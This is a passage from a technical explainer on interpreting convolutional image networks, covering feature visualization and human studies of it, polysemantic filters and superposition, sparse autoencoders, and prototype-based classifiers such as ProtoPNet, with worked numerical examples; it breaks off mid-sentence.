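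Montavon and colleagues recommend choosing the prior according to purpose. Someone checking a network for faults should use a weak prior, perhaps one that favours only natural colours, because a strong one could hide the faults. Someone who already trusts the network and wants to learn about a class needs a stronger prior. This advice is sensible but doesn't help much with a hidden filter, because nobody knows beforehand whether its pattern is a fault.

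Real images can help check what synthetic pictures suggest about a filter. In one of Olah and colleagues' examples, the first synthetic picture suggested that the filter responded to the top of a dog's head. Further pictures, which the algorithm had to make different from one another, suggested fur. The dataset images that activated the filter most strongly also suggested fur, and one of them showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

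### What people learn from the pictures

If a synthetic prototype explains a filter, someone who has seen the prototype should be able to predict the filter's response to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. For each channel, participants saw nine reference images with very high mean activation and nine with very low, then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. The references were either synthetic images made with the 2017 method or real photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline.

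The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with real ones. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with real photographs than with synthetic images and, on average, 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72% with synthetic references and 91% with real ones. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, the figures were 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople, and channels hand-picked for their clear visualizations gave no significant advantage over random ones.

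One objection is that the test favours real references because the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to predict how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good answer for anyone who wants to use the network on photographs, but the result is weaker evidence that participants understood what makes a channel respond. A participant could match two pictures of dogs on grass without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass. The new photographs also came from the extremes of each channel's activation range, which made the task easier than predicting ordinary activations.

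Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a second task to test whether people understood what causes a channel to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each with a 90 × 90 pixel square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' heads should pick the copy in which the head is still visible.

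The researchers recruited 323 people online and assigned each of them to one type of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 68% |
| Real, mixed, or real with all but one patch blurred | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images helped by only about eight percentage points, and real photographs helped almost exactly as much. The test found no evidence that optimization has its supposed advantage of isolating causes. That advantage might still exist at a finer scale than this test could measure, since a large square that covers a dog's eye will often cover much of its face too. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated a version of the earlier task online and again found real images more informative than synthetic ones.

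Both studies tested one visualization method on one network from 2014. They are strong evidence against using that method's pictures without dataset examples, but they cannot show whether a better method would work better than photographs.

### Whether the network treats them like photographs

A synthetic image could also be easy for people to interpret but activate the filter through different parts of the network than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this by feeding synthetic images back into InceptionV1. They used images made to produce high class scores, because each class score has a known label. If a synthetic cat shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same filters in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

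For each layer, the researchers used a rank correlation to measure how similarly two images activated it. They rescaled the scores so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is the typical similarity of two from different classes. For example, if two cat photographs had a correlation of 0.5, a cat and an aeroplane 0.3, and a cat photograph and a synthetic cat 0.32, the synthetic image would score (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

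Synthetic images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. In those layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a synthetic cat as to a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization might differ from photographs in low-level detail such as texture. But the mismatch extended into layers usually described as responding to object parts, and they conclude that the visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

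The conclusion is fair for the class scores and the method that Geirhos and colleagues tested. It doesn't necessarily apply to a filter halfway through the network, whose synthetic prototype passes through fewer layers. They offer the comparison as a test for any new method. Failing it is a reason to distrust a method, but passing it would not prove the method reliable. Someone who can modify a network can also make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it classifies photographs.

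The paper also covers what a visualization could guarantee in principle. Suppose the search finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both values. If nothing else is known about the filter, the best guaranteed prediction for any other image is the midpoint of the two values, which can be off by as much as half the range. Knowing that the filter belongs to a trained neural network does not improve the guarantee. The visualization can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

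Surprisingly, this limit applies even to linear filters with more than one input. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1 and compare the edge filter [−1, 1; −1, 1] with the lopsided filter [−0.1, 1.9; −1.9, 0.1]. Without ReLU, both reach their maximum of 2 on the patch [0, 1; 0, 1] and their minimum of −2 on [1, 0; 1, 0]. On the patch [0, 1; 0, 0], however, the first gives 1 and the second 1.9. Their extreme images are identical, yet the filters differ. (The squared penalty avoids this for linear filters because its optimum, w/(2λ), keeps the weights in proportion.)

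These statements are about the worst case. Filters in a trained network are clearly not the worst case, since Borowski and colleagues' participants used synthetic images to predict activations with accuracy well above chance. But the participants chose between photographs from opposite extremes of activation. Most photographs lie in the middle of the range, where, according to the theory, a picture of the maximum cannot guarantee accurate predictions. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and always looking at dataset images as well.

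### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly try to keep the synthesized image close to real images without having a generator determine how it looks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) selects photographs or crops that activate the filter strongly, then optimizes an image to match the distribution of their activations in several layers, rather than to maximize the filter's activation.

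The algorithm matches values by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 1, 7, 3, 0 on the synthetic image and 2, 5, 0, 4 on a reference photograph. Sorting the reference values gives 0, 2, 4, 5, and assigning these by rank to the synthetic values gives the targets 2, 5, 4, 0. The algorithm then reduces the squared differences between the synthetic values and their targets. Patterns can appear anywhere in the image, but repeating one across it creates too many high values and increases the error. For hidden filters, the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the filter, so that grass behind a bird has little influence on the picture for a beak filter.

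The researchers used CLIP, the separate network for images and text, to identify the class in each picture made for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. CLIP was correct for 67% of VITAL's pictures and 69% of real photographs, but for 7% of pictures from the 2017 recipe and 13% of those from MACO, a 2023 method that adjusts only the positions of the waves and fixes their strengths at typical values. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also received better ratings and more accurate descriptions.

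For 90 hidden units, Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. VITAL's images produced the higher activation in about 56% of comparisons, MACO's in 26%, and the 2017 recipe's in 31%. These rates are oddly low for methods designed to maximize activation, and Geirhos and colleagues had found that synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than natural ones. Görgün and colleagues ran the 2017 recipe with MACO's settings, which may account for some of the difference.

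VITAL's own tests also show how much its pictures depend on the reference images. When the researchers added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 67% to 47%, but ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the intended class. As with the handwritten digits, the pictures became harder to recognise without a matching change in the classifier's predictions. The references for a hidden filter are its top-activating crops, so a mistaken impression from those crops can carry over into the synthetic image.

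Görgün and colleagues repeated the occlusion task with 42 participants and nine hidden units of ResNet-50. Participants answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 recipe. These figures are much higher than those from 2021, but the network and units were different. The study compared only synthetic methods, so it doesn't show whether VITAL's pictures are more useful than the photographs VITAL starts from.

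Other recent work uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until a diffusion model's image activates the chosen units. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can express only what words can describe, and many features have no good verbal description. Their own method, EnergyDPS, skips the prompt and uses the activation's gradient to steer each step of the diffusion. It aims to draw images with probability proportional to

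p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

where p(x) is the diffusion model's estimate of how common an image is and β sets the strength of the steering. Suppose 1% of images contain a pattern that gives an activation of 5, and the rest give 0. With β = 0, the pattern appears in 1% of samples. With β = 1 it appears in 60%, and with β = 2 in more than 99%. Drawing several samples also avoids relying on a single extreme image.

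Zhou and colleagues tested 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Each feature was a combination of channels, learned by a second network, rather than a single filter. Four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures showed a common theme. The human ratings averaged 2.9 for EnergyDPS and 1.9 for MACO. The rating study included no real photographs, so it doesn't show whether these pictures are any clearer than top-activating images. The researchers acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may favour plausible pictures over unnatural patterns that the network does respond to.

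## When one filter has several meanings

The images that most strongly activate a filter often look varied, and so do synthetic prototypes of the same filter. This variety can mean that one pattern appears in different places, that one concept has different appearances, or that the filter responds to unrelated things. A filter that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic, and any single name for it is wrong.

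### Invariance, facets and unrelated patterns

Suppose the images that activate a filter most show dogs' heads at the left edge, in the centre and near the top. The filter slides over the whole image, so it responds to the head wherever it appears, and the maximum or mean of the channel hardly changes when the head moves. Because of this invariance, one picture of a dog's head describes the filter well.

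Invariance to pose takes several layers to build. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced how InceptionV1 recognises dogs' heads whichever way they face. Over three layers, the network has separate filters for heads facing left and right, and each group inhibits the other. A later filter responds to both.

Facets are different appearances of one concept. ImageNet's "grocery store" class contains rows of fruit, a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park, and the class score has to be high for all of them. Activation maximization that starts from noise tends to blend facets, because different areas of the image develop towards different ones. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, separate them by choosing better starting points. They run the roughly 1,300 training images of a class through a near copy of AlexNet and describe each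 image by its 4,096 activations in a late layer. They then compress these descriptions to two dimensions, sort them into ten clusters, and average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. Activation maximization then starts from each average. For "bell pepper", the resulting pictures included a single red pepper, several red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For a hidden filter, they replace the class's training images with the 1,000 validation images that activate the filter most.

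Researchers choose the number of clusters, so ten pictures don't prove that a filter has ten facets. Forcing several synthetic pictures to differ, as in the dog-fur example, showed that another filter responds to many kinds of ball. However, as *Feature Visualization* acknowledges, this method can also add unrelated details, such as eyes.

The best-known polysemantic unit is unit 55 in mixed4e, a layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues report that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The synthetic pictures show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature. The researchers therefore reject the explanation that the unit detects a common pattern, such as two round shapes side by side, which would fit both eyes and headlights.

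A cat's leg has no pair of round shapes, so the round-shapes explanation fails for at least one of the three cases. People could still overlook a subtler pattern common to all three, so a better test is to check which earlier filters drive each response.

The boundary between facets and polysemanticity isn't sharp. A row of artichokes and a shopfront look no more alike than a cat and a car, and they count as facets only because they share a class label. A hidden filter has no such label, so the filter that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found, which responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats, might be polysemantic, or it might respond to whatever an object stands on. One practical criterion is how later layers use the response. The cases are facets if later layers treat them all the same way, as with left-facing and right-facing dogs, and the filter is polysemantic if later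 layers have to separate the cases again.

### The argument for the single filter

If a filter can mix cats with cars, it is worth asking why anyone describes a network filter by filter. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Each filter's output passes through its own ReLU before later weights combine it with others, so the channels are separate steps in the computation.
2. Training therefore tends to align useful patterns with single filters rather than with arbitrary mixtures of them.
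3. Each filter carries only one such pattern.
4. Later layers compute their results from these activations, so anyone who knows every filter's pattern and all the later weights can work out what the network does.

Mixed channels are not interchangeable with the original channels when ReLU is applied. For example, ReLU turns two channels with values 4 and −2 into 4 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (4 − 2)/√2 = 1.41 and (−2 − 4)/√2 = −4.24. ReLU then leaves 1.41 and 0, and undoing the rotation gives 1 and 1 instead of 4 and 0.

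Researchers test whether training aligns patterns with filters by comparing filters with other directions, where a direction is any weighted combination of a layer's channels. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random directions. They found both sets equally coherent and concluded that single units were no more interpretable than random directions. In a classifier of handwritten digits, for example, the images that most activated one random direction shared a round stroke at the top.

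Bau and colleagues tested this conclusion with the labelled pixels of Network Dissection. They took the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained on 205 types of scene and replaced the layer's output f(x) with Qf(x), where Q is a random rotation of the 256-dimensional space. Undoing the rotation before the rest of the network, g, leaves the predictions unchanged, because g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). If concepts lay along arbitrary directions, the rotated channels should have matched as many different concepts as the original ones. They matched 80% fewer, and partial rotations caused smaller drops.

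A two-channel example shows why mixing has this effect. Suppose a lamp gives activations of (6, 0) and a bed gives (0, 6). The 45-degree rotation changes these to (4.24, −4.24) and (4.24, 4.24). The two points are still the same distance apart, but the first channel now has the same value for both, so it can't be used to tell them apart. With 256 channels, a random direction typically gives each original channel a weight of about 1/16, positive or negative, so no single pattern dominates.

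*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, and the number of concepts dropped in both. It also retrained the later layers of a network that started at 50.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original channels and to 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore classify about as well with channels that are much harder to interpret.

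The longer study also helps explain the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues. Some rotated directions, such as one for heads, had very consistent top images but a lower IoU over the whole dataset. The 2013 result shows that coherent top images are common, even along random directions, so they are weak evidence that a filter is special. The rotation experiment shows that filters match labelled concepts more often than random directions do. It doesn't show that filters are the best directions, because a random mixture of 256 channels is a weak baseline. It also doesn't show that each filter has one meaning, because the count uses only each filter's best label.

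The alignment also depends on training. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that batch normalization, which rescales each channel during training, significantly reduced the number of concepts matched, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% with it and about 50.0% without).

### Three features in two channels

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that each filter responds to one pattern. Olah and colleagues found a filter for a single pattern in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1. It responds to cars, with windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no dedicated car filter and instead spreads the car response across several filters that mainly respond to dogs.

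They call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has filters. Suppose a layer has only two channels, and a later layer needs to know about dogs, cats and cars. Let a dog activate channel 1, a cat channel 2, and a car both channels equally. As directions of length 1, these are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707). A later filter can measure each feature by multiplying the two activations by the feature's direction and adding the products. For features of strength 10, the results are:

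| Present at this position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Dog measure | Cat measure | Car measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7.07 |
| Cat | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.07 |
| Car | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 10 |
| Dog and cat | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14.14 |

The 7.07 in the car column for a dog is interference, a response to a feature that isn't there. The later filters can remove it by subtracting 7.07 and applying ReLU. A dog, a cat or a car alone then gives 2.93 on the correct measure and 0 on the others. But a dog and a cat together give 7.07 on the car measure, more than the 2.93 for a real car. Superposition works only if the features rarely occur together, which is plausible for cars and dogs within one receptive field.

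With more channels, interference can be much smaller. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.06, compared with 0.707 here. A layer can therefore hold many more nearly separate directions than it has channels.

The example also shows how top images can hide a second meaning. Dogs activate channel 1 at 10 and cars at 7.07, so with enough dogs in the dataset, every top image will show a dog. The channel would then seem to detect only dogs, although it also responds strongly to every car.

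### Scoring filters without human raters

Polysemanticity matters less if it is rare, but finding out how readable a network's filters are takes many human judgements. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses in Borowski and colleagues' task of choosing between two new images, but covered only 767 units in nine models. Among these units, those from larger models or models trained on larger datasets were not more interpretable.

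Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a similarity measure whose developers fitted it to human judgements of which images look alike. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new images. With s(q, E) as the mean similarity of image q to the images in E, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

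p = σ( α · [ s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻) ] )

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to human answers. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

For the 767 units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The researchers also used the score to pick untested units from two networks, the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring in each. In a new experiment with 236 people, the high-scoring units were easier than random ones, and the low-scoring units were harder. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the predictions came before the human answers.

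Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models for interpretability. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, had the highest average. Much of the work on interpreting filters has used this network, including the work on the cat-and-car unit, so it has studied filters that are unusually easy to interpret.

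The scores can also be used to test superposition. If networks mix features because they lack channels, wider layers should be easier to read. Among convolutional and linear layers, width and ease of reading had a correlation of 0.94. This fits superposition but doesn't establish it, because the figure comes from the averages of only five groups of layers, and the researchers note that width may go together with other properties, such as depth.

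A high score doesn't prove that a filter has one meaning. Suppose two images of the same subject have a similarity of 0.7, images of different subjects have 0.3, and α is 5. A filter whose reference images all show cats scores σ(5 × 0.4) = 0.88 for a new cat. If half of the reference images show cars instead, the mean similarity to them falls to 0.5 and the score to σ(5 × 0.2) = 0.73, which is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. If all the cars rank below the top images, as in the two-channel example, the score may not drop at all.

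### Splitting a filter by what drives it

Two images can activate a filter equally strongly for different reasons. Suppose a filter computes 2 × whiskers + fur + 2 × chrome + headlights, where each word stands for an earlier filter's activation. A cat with whiskers at 4 and fur at 2 gives 10, and so does a car with chrome at 4 and headlights at 2. The contributions from the four earlier filters are (8, 2, 0, 0) for the cat and (0, 0, 8, 2) for the car.

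Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use such contributions to split one filter into several "virtual" ones. For filter k, they calculate the contribution of each filter i in the layer below as

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

that is, its activation multiplied by the effect on Aₖ of a small change in it. They do this for the 100 images that activate the filter most, then sort the resulting lists of contributions into clusters. Each cluster becomes a virtual filter with its own set of example images. For a new image, the method calculates the contributions again and chooses the nearest cluster.

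An earlier method clusters the activations of the filter's whole layer instead. These activations reflect everything in the image, whether or not it affects the filter. For example, one unit that Dreyer and colleagues examined responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its top images also contain various aeroplanes and boats, which make the layer's activations differ even though the unit responds to the same pattern in each image. Such objects have little effect on the contributions.

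In the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, PURE separated one unit's images into lipsticks and boars. It split another unit's images into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which look more like two facets of one concept. Across three ResNets, PURE produced better-separated groups than the activation method, measured by distances between CLIP embeddings of the crops. Its groups were almost as well separated as those made by clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, another large vision model. The comparison used no human raters, and the paper calls for human feedback and controlled tests.

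The main computation is a partial backward pass for each image. A more serious limitation is that the clustering always returns the number of groups the user requests, so with two groups, even a unit that responds only to coral would be split into two virtual filters. Using only the top 100 images also leaves out any meaning that produces weaker activations, such as the cars in channel 1.

### Sparse autoencoders

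PURE keeps the filter and sorts its images. A sparse autoencoder replaces the filters with a new set of directions. It is a small second network, trained on the activations of a layer whose weights stay fixed. For the D activations z at one position, it computes

s = ReLU(Wz + b), ẑ = Vs + c

where s has more entries than z, and training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ sᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of z, and the second rewards using few features. In the two-channel example, the autoencoder could describe a car, (7.07, 7.07), as 7.07 dog plus 7.07 cat, with a penalty of 14.14λ, or as 10 car, with a penalty of 10λ, so it would favour the car. This preference causes an error when a dog and a cat appear together. The correct description, 10 dog plus 10 cat, has a penalty of 20λ, while 14.14 car has a penalty of only 14.14λ. Both give the same activations,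 so the layer has already lost the information needed to tell them apart, and sparsity can't recover it.

The penalty also shrinks every feature. If a feature has strength a and nothing else is active, the best value of s is a − λ/2. With λ = 2, a strength of 10 becomes 9, and a strength of 1 becomes 0. Newer Top-k autoencoders avoid this by keeping the k strongest features and setting the rest to zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to such autoencoders on vision models. Its main measure of success is the Monosemanticity Score, introduced in 2025, which measures how similar a feature's top images are. Like any test on top images, the score can miss a second meaning that doesn't appear in them.

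Evidence that these features are easier to read than filters is mixed. In an exploratory comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in their score between a vision model's original channels and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* had also found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit is active and how easily people understand it. Neither result covers the newer autoencoders. Zhou and colleagues visualized DINOv3 features from one of these, and raters described the pictures made by EnergyDPS more consistently than those made by other methods. But the study didn't compare the features with single channels, so it can't show whether the autoencoder helped.

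Other recent work looks for evidence beyond the images that activate a feature most strongly. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) feeds a blank white image to a vision model, artificially activates one autoencoder feature, and has a language model describe what the image appears to show. This tests what the feature causes, but photographs may never put the model in the same state. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trains a simple classifier on the features, deletes those with the largest weights for a class, and measures the loss in accuracy. This tests whether features with coherent images are also the ones that matter for classification.

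Autoencoders are large compared with the networks they explain. For a layer with 2,048 channels, an autoencoder with eight times as many features has 16,384 features, each of which still needs a label. Its two weight matrices contain about 67 million numbers, more than twice as many as the whole of ResNet-50. Researchers must also choose the number of features, check how many never activate, and allow for the part of z that the reconstruction misses, which may include what a particular prediction depended on.

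### What this means for prototypes

A filter with one meaning can serve as a prototype with one picture, but a filter with several facets needs a picture for each. For a polysemantic filter, even a full set of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because the classification head applies the same weight whichever meaning activated the filter. Suppose the ResNet-50 unit that responds to lipsticks and boars has a weight of 1.5 for the class "wild boar". A pooled activation of 2 then adds 3 to that class's score, whether it comes from a boar or a lipstick. If it comes from a lipstick, a picture of a boar would be a false explanation of the increase.

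PURE can choose the right picture for each image, but both virtual filters share the same weight in the head, so other filters must offset the points that a lipstick adds to the "wild boar" score. Borycki and colleagues instead change the basis of the last feature map before treating its channels as prototypes.

Describing a filter by several weighted concepts also seems to work better than using just one. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used a crowdsourced study to compare five methods of explaining vision neurons. Linear Explanations, which describes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, clearly performed best. The equivalent for a prototype is a set of weighted pictures, which is more accurate than a single picture but harder to take in at a glance.

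## Prototypes in classifiers that compare image parts

The prototypes described so far are pictures that researchers attach to a filter or a class after training. A classifier can also have built-in prototypes, which are vectors that it compares with each image to compute the class scores. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) describe the word "prototype" as "overloaded" in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, and it has at least three common meanings in work on image networks.

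### What "prototype" can mean

Northern cardinals are a useful test case because the males are red and the females are mostly brown. Suppose a collection has photographs of 80 males and 20 females.

In data analysis, a prototype is a typical member of a dataset. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, gives the example of clustering algorithms that must use real data points as cluster centres. If an algorithm can choose only one prototype from a set of cardinal photographs, it will probably choose a male, which doesn't show what females look like. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that prototypes alone are rarely enough for this reason. Its algorithm, MMD-critic, also selects criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly, such as the female cardinals here. If the algorithm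 could choose two prototypes, one would probably be a female, and the criticisms would be rarer cases, such as a young bird in moult.

A synthetic prototype for the class "cardinal" might show a red bird, a brown bird or a blend, depending on where the optimization starts. It might not show either plumage clearly if the network recognises cardinals by their crest and orange beak.

A learned prototype is a vector in feature space that training adjusts along with the network's weights. A classifier might learn one vector for red wings and another for brown wings, or a single vector for the beak, which looks much the same in both sexes. Changing a learned prototype can change the class scores, whereas replacing the typical photograph or the synthetic picture does not.

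A learned prototype doesn't have to resemble any real example. Li and colleagues mention classifiers for classes with very few labelled images, which use the mean of those images' feature vectors as the only prototype. For cardinals, the mean would lie between red and brown and might not match any bird. Li and colleagues instead want every prototype to be very close or identical to a training example, and allow several per class.

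### Prototypes of whole images

Their network contains an autoencoder. The encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that list. For handwritten digits, the encoder reduces 784 pixels to 40 numbers. Each of the network's 15 prototypes is also a list of 40 numbers, so the decoder can turn it into a picture. To classify an image, the network computes the squared distance from its 40 numbers to each prototype. Each class score is a weighted sum of the 15 distances.

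Since these are distances and not similarities, the most important weights are negative. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class "0", so the farther an image is from this prototype, the lower its score for that class.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

- the classification error
- the reconstruction error of the autoencoder
- the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training image
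- the average squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype.

Li and colleagues tested the last two terms on pictures of cars. Without the term that pulls prototypes towards training images, the decoded prototypes didn't look like real cars. Without the term that pulls training images towards prototypes, some prototypes resembled each other and the set didn't cover the data.

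On handwritten digits, the network classified 99.22% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. Three of the prototypes looked like 6s with differently shaped loops, so the network had learned variants of the digit without anyone labelling them. Another prototype looked like a 2, but its weights linked it more strongly to "7" (−4.82) and "8" (−4.14) than to "2" (−2.69). Someone who saw only the picture would misjudge its effect, so even a built-in prototype has to be interpreted together with its weights.

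Comparing whole images is less suitable for photographs, where a bird may appear in any pose and position. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder also fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of images and needs no decoder.

### How ProtoPNet computes a class score

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of a standard classifier such as VGG-16, already trained on ImageNet, and adds two more. Together, these layers turn a 224 × 224 photograph into a 7 × 7 × D feature map Z, where D is 128, 256 or 512. The last of these layers uses a sigmoid instead of ReLU, so every activation in Z lies between 0 and 1.

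Each prototype pⱼ is a vector of D numbers, the same length as the list of activations at one position. The network compares every prototype with every position in four steps:

1. Compute the squared distance d²[h, w, j] = Σₖ (Z[h, w, k] − pⱼ[k])².
2. Turn it into a similarity, s[h, w, j] = log( (d²[h, w, j] + 1) / (d²[h, w, j] + ε) ), where ε is a small constant.
3. Keep the largest similarity over all positions, gⱼ = max s[h, w, j].
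4. Compute the score of class n as W[n, 1] · g₁ + W[n, 2] · g₂ + …, and apply softmax to the scores.

The logarithm makes the similarity much higher for close matches than for moderate ones. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a perfect match gives 9.21. The constant ε keeps the similarity of a perfect match finite.

The similarities before step 3 form a 7 × 7 grid for each prototype. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph produces a heatmap of where the image resembles the prototype. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matches a head prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.50, and the wing matches a wing prototype with a similarity of 4.39. A list of such matches, each with its weight, explains the class score.

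### Two classes and three prototypes

Suppose a small ProtoPNet has two channels, a 2 × 2 feature map and two classes. "Cardinal" has a prototype for red wings, (0.9, 0.1), and one for brown wings, (0.5, 0.5). "Blue jay" has a prototype for blue wings, (0.1, 0.9). (The real network gives every class the same number, but three keeps the arithmetic short.) A photograph of a female cardinal gives these squared distances:

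| Part of the photograph | Activations | Red wing | Brown wing | Blue wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Head | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Branch | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Sky | (0, 0) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The smallest distance in each column gives the largest similarity, which is 1.61 for the red wing, 4.61 for the brown wing and 2.16 for the blue wing. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, "cardinal" scores 6.21 (the sum of 1.61 and 4.61 before rounding) and "blue jay" scores 2.16. Softmax turns these scores into a 98.3% probability of a cardinal.

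The brown-wing prototype accounts for most of the score. A male would get most of his score from the red-wing prototype instead, so one class can cover both plumages without needing a single vector that fits both. However, the closest match to the blue-wing prototype is the bird's head. This can happen because the network compares activations, and none of the four steps restricts a wing prototype to wings.

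### Training the prototypes

Training has three stages, which can be repeated. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, while the weights W stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for all others. At this stage, the cardinal in the example would score 5.13 for "cardinal" and −0.95 for "blue jay". Resembling another class's prototype lowers a photograph's score for its own class, so training tends to move the photograph's features and that prototype apart.

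Training minimizes the classification error plus λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep, where λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. The cluster loss, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any part of an image and any prototype of its own class, averaged over the training images. The separation loss, Sep, is the negative of the same average computed with the prototypes of all other classes. The female cardinal contributes 0.01 to Clst and −0.13 to Sep. Training is meant to reduce the 0.01 and increase the 0.13.

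The cluster loss only requires each image to be close to one prototype of its class. A class can therefore have separate red and brown prototypes, but a single beak prototype would satisfy the loss just as well. The losses also don't distinguish a bird from its surroundings. If one species always appeared over water in the training photographs, a patch of water could be a good prototype for it. Chen and colleagues found prototypes that corresponded to background. They remove those whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, but this wouldn't remove a water prototype if water appeared with only one species.

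### Projection onto real patches

After the first stage, a prototype is still an arbitrary vector that may not correspond exactly to anything in a photograph. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest activations found at any single position in the feature maps of its class's training images.

The prototype is then identical to the vector that the convolutional layers compute at one position of one training image. To show the prototype, Chen and colleagues run that image through the network, enlarge the prototype's heatmap to the size of the image, and cut out the smallest rectangle that contains all pixels whose heatmap values are at or above the 95th percentile. This method doesn't need a decoder to turn the vector into an image, but the rectangle may not include everything that influenced the vector.

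Projection changes the class scores because it moves the prototypes. Suppose the nearest training patch to the brown-wing prototype has activations (0.6, 0.5). Projection then moves the prototype by 0.1, which raises its squared distance to the female cardinal's wing from 0.01 to 0.02. The similarity falls from 4.61 to 3.93 and the cardinal score falls from 6.21 to 5.54, which is still well above the blue jay score of 2.16.

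Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when such a change cannot alter a correct prediction. Its main conditions are that each prototype moves only a limited fraction of its distance from the image's nearest part, that this nearest part stays the same, and that every prototype of the correct class is within a distance of less than 1. Each class must have the same number of prototypes, m, with weights of 1 for its own prototypes and 0 for the rest. Then the correct class loses at most

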